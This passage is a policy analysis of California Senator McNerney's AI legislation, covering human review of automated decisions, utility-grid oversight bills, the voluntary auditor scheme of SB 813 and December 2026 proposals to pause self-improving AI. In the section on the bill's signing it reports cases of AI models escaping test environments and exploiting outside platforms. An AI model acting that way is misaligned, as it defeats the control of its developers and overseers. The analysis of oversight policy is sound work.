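SB 947 offers some protection because the reviewer has to corroborate the decision, not just sign it. But it doesn't require the reviewer to have relevant expertise, enough time or the freedom to disagree. If Rosa's warehouse sends one reviewer 60 flags in an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has an average of eight minutes for each.

A draft of McNerney's power-grid bill, SB 1011, required reviewers to have expertise in the area, enough time and data to evaluate the output, and authority to reject it without penalty. It also prohibited performance targets that made rejection impractical. Amendments in May 2026 apparently replaced this list with a general duty to keep enough staff for "meaningful" review, based on the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026). The original list would have suited SB 947 well.

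### Critical infrastructure

McNerney had first applied the principle to physical systems in SB 833, in 2025. The bill would have made state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure, such as energy, transport and emergency services, require human oversight of AI. People would have monitored the AI in real time, and its proposed actions would have needed their approval before taking effect. McNerney argued that California, as a world leader in developing AI, had to make sure its use was safe and beneficial. The Senate passed the bill 36–0, according to *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, from the senator's office. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that the bill then stalled in the Assembly.

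SB 1011, which McNerney introduced on 10 February 2026, covered only electric and gas utilities. In a statement included in *SB 1011* (2026), by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, he accepted that AI could make the grid more efficient and speed up the response to wildfires. But he argued that AI also makes things up, and that without oversight its errors could cause equipment failures, blackouts or life-threatening hazards. He also wanted to protect utility workers from displacement. The bill's first version required human approval of every output from a high-risk automated decision system, a licensed engineer's approval for engineering decisions, and 18 months of testing before use.

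Committee staff pointed out that the bill's definition of ADS was broad enough to cover safety devices that utilities already use and that involve no AI. An automatic recloser cuts power when it detects a fault on a line and restores it if the fault clears. Automatic valves can shut off gas in an earthquake. These devices could not do their job if a person had to approve each action. The association of municipal utilities called the bill a "de-facto ban" on ADS.

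Rosa's employer can wait a day for a second opinion, and she would lose a job if the decision were wrong. When a gas pipe ruptures, waiting is dangerous. People can still control an automatic shut-off valve by choosing its settings, testing it and keeping the power to override it, which fits McNerney's slogan. Oddly, McNerney, a former energy engineer, began with a rule that left so little room for this kind of control.

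The May version was more workable. It covered only AI models and required the state's utilities commission to write standards by 2028, including where in the process human review should come. A committee approved it 5 to 2 on 14 May. Two weeks later the Senate moved it to the inactive file at McNerney's request.

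## The safety of advanced AI and the case for acting early

McNerney's bills on human oversight cover software that an employer or a utility uses for a particular task. In an interview on his California State Senate website, given when he entered the Senate, he said he also worried about AI doing damage that nobody instructed it to do. He said people who use AI illegally or unsafely should be held accountable.

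### From everyday harms to "threats to humanity"

In March 2025, an expert panel that Newsom had set up published a report on governing frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. McNerney saw it as a good sign for two bills he was about to introduce, presumably SB 813 and SB 833. In *Inside Newsom's AI panel report*, an item on his office's website, he cited its call for third-party assessments and "its warning about the possibility of AI inducing harm".

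That could cover almost anything, and at first McNerney's office gave fairly familiar harms as examples. When the Senate passed SB 813 in January 2026, *CA Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* listed psychological harm to children, bias, fraud, election tampering, deepfakes and job displacement, among others. *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* gave nearly the same list on 30 August. Neither list included AI escaping human control or the biological weapons he had written about in 2024.

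McNerney sounded much more alarmed ten days later, when Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. He warned of "real threats to humanity" from top AI systems working together with AI agents, and said "we learned" of these threats that week (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office).

McNerney didn't name the event he meant, but it was probably Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon, a researcher, announced on 8 September that he had left because he no longer thought anyone could develop the technology safely. According to Common Dreams, he said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 percent. Neither man mentioned agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in the warnings as reported,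 so McNerney may have had something else in mind as well.

If he did mean Coxon, "learned" is too strong. The resignation revealed how frightened some insiders were, but it added no evidence about what the systems could do. McNerney had better evidence available. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident in July. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that by November there had been dozens of cases of AI models escaping their test environments and exploiting vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Those cases are close to what he had feared in his first weeks as a state senator. They show that models can get past the limits their developers set, but they fall far short of showing that models could kill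 everyone.

McNerney was due to speak about AI safety risks to world leaders and experts at the United Nations in New York on 24 September, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *McNerney speaking at United Nations on AI safety risks*. Two days earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres used his last address to the General Assembly to urge governments to regulate AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). There appears to be no public record of McNerney's remarks.

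### How SB 813 changed

McNerney introduced SB 813, his main answer to the risks of advanced AI, in March 2025 as a "third-way" model. He argued that independent experts could keep up with the technology better than the Legislature could, without subjecting developers to "endless red tape". Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said that asking existing institutions to design AI governance was like asking the ancient Greeks for a Beethoven sonata. Both comments appear in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from the senator's office.

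Under the original plan, the attorney general would accredit private panels called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). The panels would write safety standards, certify developers who chose to meet them, and revoke the certificates of those who fell short. Each panel would have to explain how it would handle specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and AI models acting autonomously or escaping their developers' systems, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

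In return, certified developers would get legal protection. If a certified model injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to rebut this. For example, if a certified medical chatbot recommended ten times the right dose of a drug, the patient would need evidence that the developer had been careless, and the developer would hold most of that evidence.

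The presumption was gone by the time the Senate voted in January 2026. This was better for people whom AI injures, but it took away a company's strongest reason to volunteer. Later amendments changed who would oversee the assessors and who would write the standards:

| Version | Who oversees the assessors | Who writes safety standards | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Private panels (MROs) | Certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care |
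| January 2026 | New state commission | Independent verification organizations (IVOs), industry by industry | Presumption removed |
| July 2026 | New state commission | The commission, in two tiers | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No state body; working groups help identify standards | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The commission in the July version would have had seven members. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Amendments on 24 August dealt with this objection by removing the commission and its duty to write standards.

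Some summaries still describe a commission, including the one at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but the enacted text on the same page doesn't create one. Its main provisions are:

- By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them.
- The agency must consider whether an applicant has the technical expertise to assess AI risks and is independent of the companies it assesses.
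- Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency on standards and criteria.
- No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop or operate AI in California.

IVOs must report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report their findings. An earlier version of the bill required the annual report to address whether existing measures were adequate against the risks observed. Under the final law, the public might never learn that a model did badly in an assessment.

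The enacted text also omits all the dangers listed in the first draft. McNerney said at the signing that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks", but the state itself will only assess the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that do this work. If the agency takes until the deadline, and designates the first IVOs after that, their first annual reports won't arrive before 2029.

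### Objections to SB 813

The law's obvious weakness is that it is voluntary. A careful developer may ask for an assessment, but a reckless one, whose models need it more, may decline. McNerney didn't explain why the tech moguls he had not trusted to observe a voluntary pause would submit to voluntary assessments.

His office compared the bill to electrical standards and to LEED, a rating system for green buildings. But electrical standards protect people largely because building codes make them compulsory. LEED is voluntary, which makes it closer to SB 813, but a developer who ignores it makes a building less efficient without endangering strangers.

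Other proposals already went further. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside safety auditors every year. It was the first US law to require such auditors, according to the office of Sen. Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote California's main law on frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Amodei had also called in June for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, so by then he was asking for stricter rules for his own company than McNerney was.

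McNerney's best defense is that mandatory audits need competent auditors. The Chamber and other business groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" when they opposed AB 1405, a related bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Committee staff concluded that earlier California proposals for mandatory audits had failed mainly because nobody had settled who could do them and by what rules. SB 813 starts to settle this, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. A later law could then require companies to use those auditors.

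In a letter to McNerney, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, argued for the opposite order, with lawmakers first deciding which uses of AI need outside checks. It also feared that companies would feel they had to get audits to defend themselves in court. If so, the law would have some force even though the audits were voluntary. The group was right, though, that the bill gave no clear process for deciding which standards count. OpenAI, a member of the group, backed compulsory audits in Illinois while the group opposed voluntary ones in California.

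A more serious problem is capture, meaning that assessors come to serve the companies they assess. Under SB 813, those companies can pay an IVO at market rates. The payment can't depend on the result, but the IVO's chance of being hired again can. An IVO that earns 40 percent of its income from one AI company has a good reason not to upset that company, even if the fee for each assessment is fixed. The agency can suspend an IVO whose conflicts impair its independence, but such conflicts will be hard to detect if nobody sees the findings. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators, which would help reduce capture. McNerney's law doesn't include either kind of funding.

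SB 813's sponsor, Fathom, also had an interest in the bill. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and often helps write it. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes this model of AI governance. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said the first version would give developers "a strong competitive advantage". That sounds more like a pitch to companies than a safety argument, and the first version did include the liability shield.

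But the final text left out the shield, so Fathom hardly dictated it. The bill's supporters also included Oakland Privacy and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. Fathom's role is a reason to read the bill carefully, but the payment rules are more worrying.

### The case for state action

McNerney has used much the same argument for acting early since March 2025. It comes to this:

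1. AI can improve people's lives.
2. It also poses significant risks, and effective guardrails are missing.
3. Washington is "unable or unwilling" to provide them.
4. California is a world leader in developing AI, so "it's incumbent on our state" to make it safe.

The benefits of AI, which few people dispute, explain why McNerney preferred flexible standards to strict rules. But they don't show which rules would do more harm than good.

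California had some AI safeguards, though they were weaker than McNerney wanted. SB 53, Wiener's 2025 law, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report safety problems to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as Leathley (2026) explained in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Nobody outside the companies had to check whether the frameworks worked. McNerney was right about that gap, although a voluntary law leaves much of it open.

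Members of Congress did propose AI legislation. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed IVOs twice a year. In July a bipartisan pair of House members proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the federal government track the extent to which AI is building its own successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. These were only proposals, so McNerney could still say that Washington had not acted.

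His charge became harder to sustain three weeks after he repeated it at the signing. On 29 September, AI companies made voluntary commitments with President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December the White House said six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

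The accord has obvious weaknesses. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, and because the accord is voluntary, they can break it without breaking the law. McNerney can't object that it is voluntary, though, because SB 813 is too. The federal plan could put auditors inside the largest companies a year before California has to decide who qualifies as an auditor. SB 813's rules on independence could still help show which of those auditors deserve trust.

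California is home to much of the AI industry, which gives it expertise and direct authority over many of the companies. That doesn't mean California has to act first. Illinois, which is not the center of the industry, has a stricter audit law. California's position also gives it a reason to regulate the industry lightly, and in 2025 McNerney's office promised that SB 813 would "cement" the state's lead in AI innovation.

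### Preemption and differing state rules

In 2025 Congress considered banning all state regulation of AI, which threatened California's plans (Axios, *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban*, 2025). The US Senate failed to attach a five-year ban to Trump's tax-and-spending bill on 1 July. A week later, McNerney told a conference that the ban "could come back in different forms" and that if the president wanted something, "he can get this Congress to do it". He urged fellow lawmakers to write AI laws that could survive such a ban (Wu, *Craft Congress-Proof AI Law, State Senator Says*, 2025).

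That remark undercuts half of his slogan, because a Congress that could ban state AI laws at the president's request could also pass AI rules at his request. By McNerney's own account, then, the problem was mostly that Congress was unwilling to act.

In January 2026 McNerney presented SB 813 as a way around federal preemption of state AI laws. If Washington preempted those laws, he said, standards would be "the only tool" left. This is plausible up to a point, because a ban on state regulation might not reach a scheme that doesn't regulate anyone. But Congress could write the ban broadly enough to cover state designations of auditors, or the bill's clause about lawsuits. "Only" is also an exaggeration, because California could probably still set conditions on the AI it buys, and people could probably still sue under ordinary negligence law.

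Congress may be less likely to override a law that imposes no duties on AI companies, but the lack of duties also means the law protects the public less.

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that state schemes would multiply and set incompatible "best practices". Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own versions. This isn't a strong argument against SB 813, which directs the agency to align its criteria with existing frameworks where practicable and to accept audits already done for similar purposes. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company can ignore it if it seems redundant. The objection is much stronger against compulsory rules, because a developer that releases one model nationwide would have to satisfy every state's rules.

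### The December 2026 bills

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, McNerney moved from voluntary assessments to compulsory limits. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes two measures to him. One would pause the development of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. The other would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators set up under an earlier bill, apparently the IVOs of SB 813.

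KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) almost certainly describes the same package, and also mentions safety standards and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

Josh Becker, a Menlo Park Democrat, introduced a separate bill the same day with Attorney General Rob Bonta. It would require frontier developers to report monthly on their use of computing power, and would let the Office of Emergency Services limit AI research when progress becomes dangerously fast. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls these restrictions "speed limits". Becker's bill would let development continue until officials find a danger, whereas McNerney's pause would begin before any such finding.

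Newsom had already recommended measures on 18 November that included mandatory independent testing, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap self-improvement. McNerney's moratorium goes further than a cap. It conflicts less with his earlier skepticism about pauses than it may seem to, because he had doubted that companies would stop voluntarily, and the moratorium would legally require them to.

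The bill's effect depends largely on how it defines self-improvement. If the pause covers only AI that designs a successor with no human input, a company could avoid it by having an engineer approve each step. If it covers any use of AI in AI research, it would disrupt work that developers already do every day. A company might also move the work out of California, in which case the danger would remain and the state would lose its authority over the work.

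More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, had asked the US government in July to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Their request supports McNerney's concern, but it was for something much wider than a pause in one state.

The oversight bill relies on evaluators that California may not designate until 2028, so it would need either an earlier deadline or a temporary substitute. The bill would also make it more important who pays the evaluators, because a company that paid for continuous oversight would be a permanent client.

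Both measures are more vulnerable to federal preemption than SB 813 because they would impose duties on companies. McNerney advised his colleagues in 2025 to write laws that Congress could not easily override, but a compulsory moratorium on frontier research is one of the state laws Congress would be most tempted to block. Newsom's term ends in January, so if the Legislature passes the bills, his successor will decide whether to sign them.
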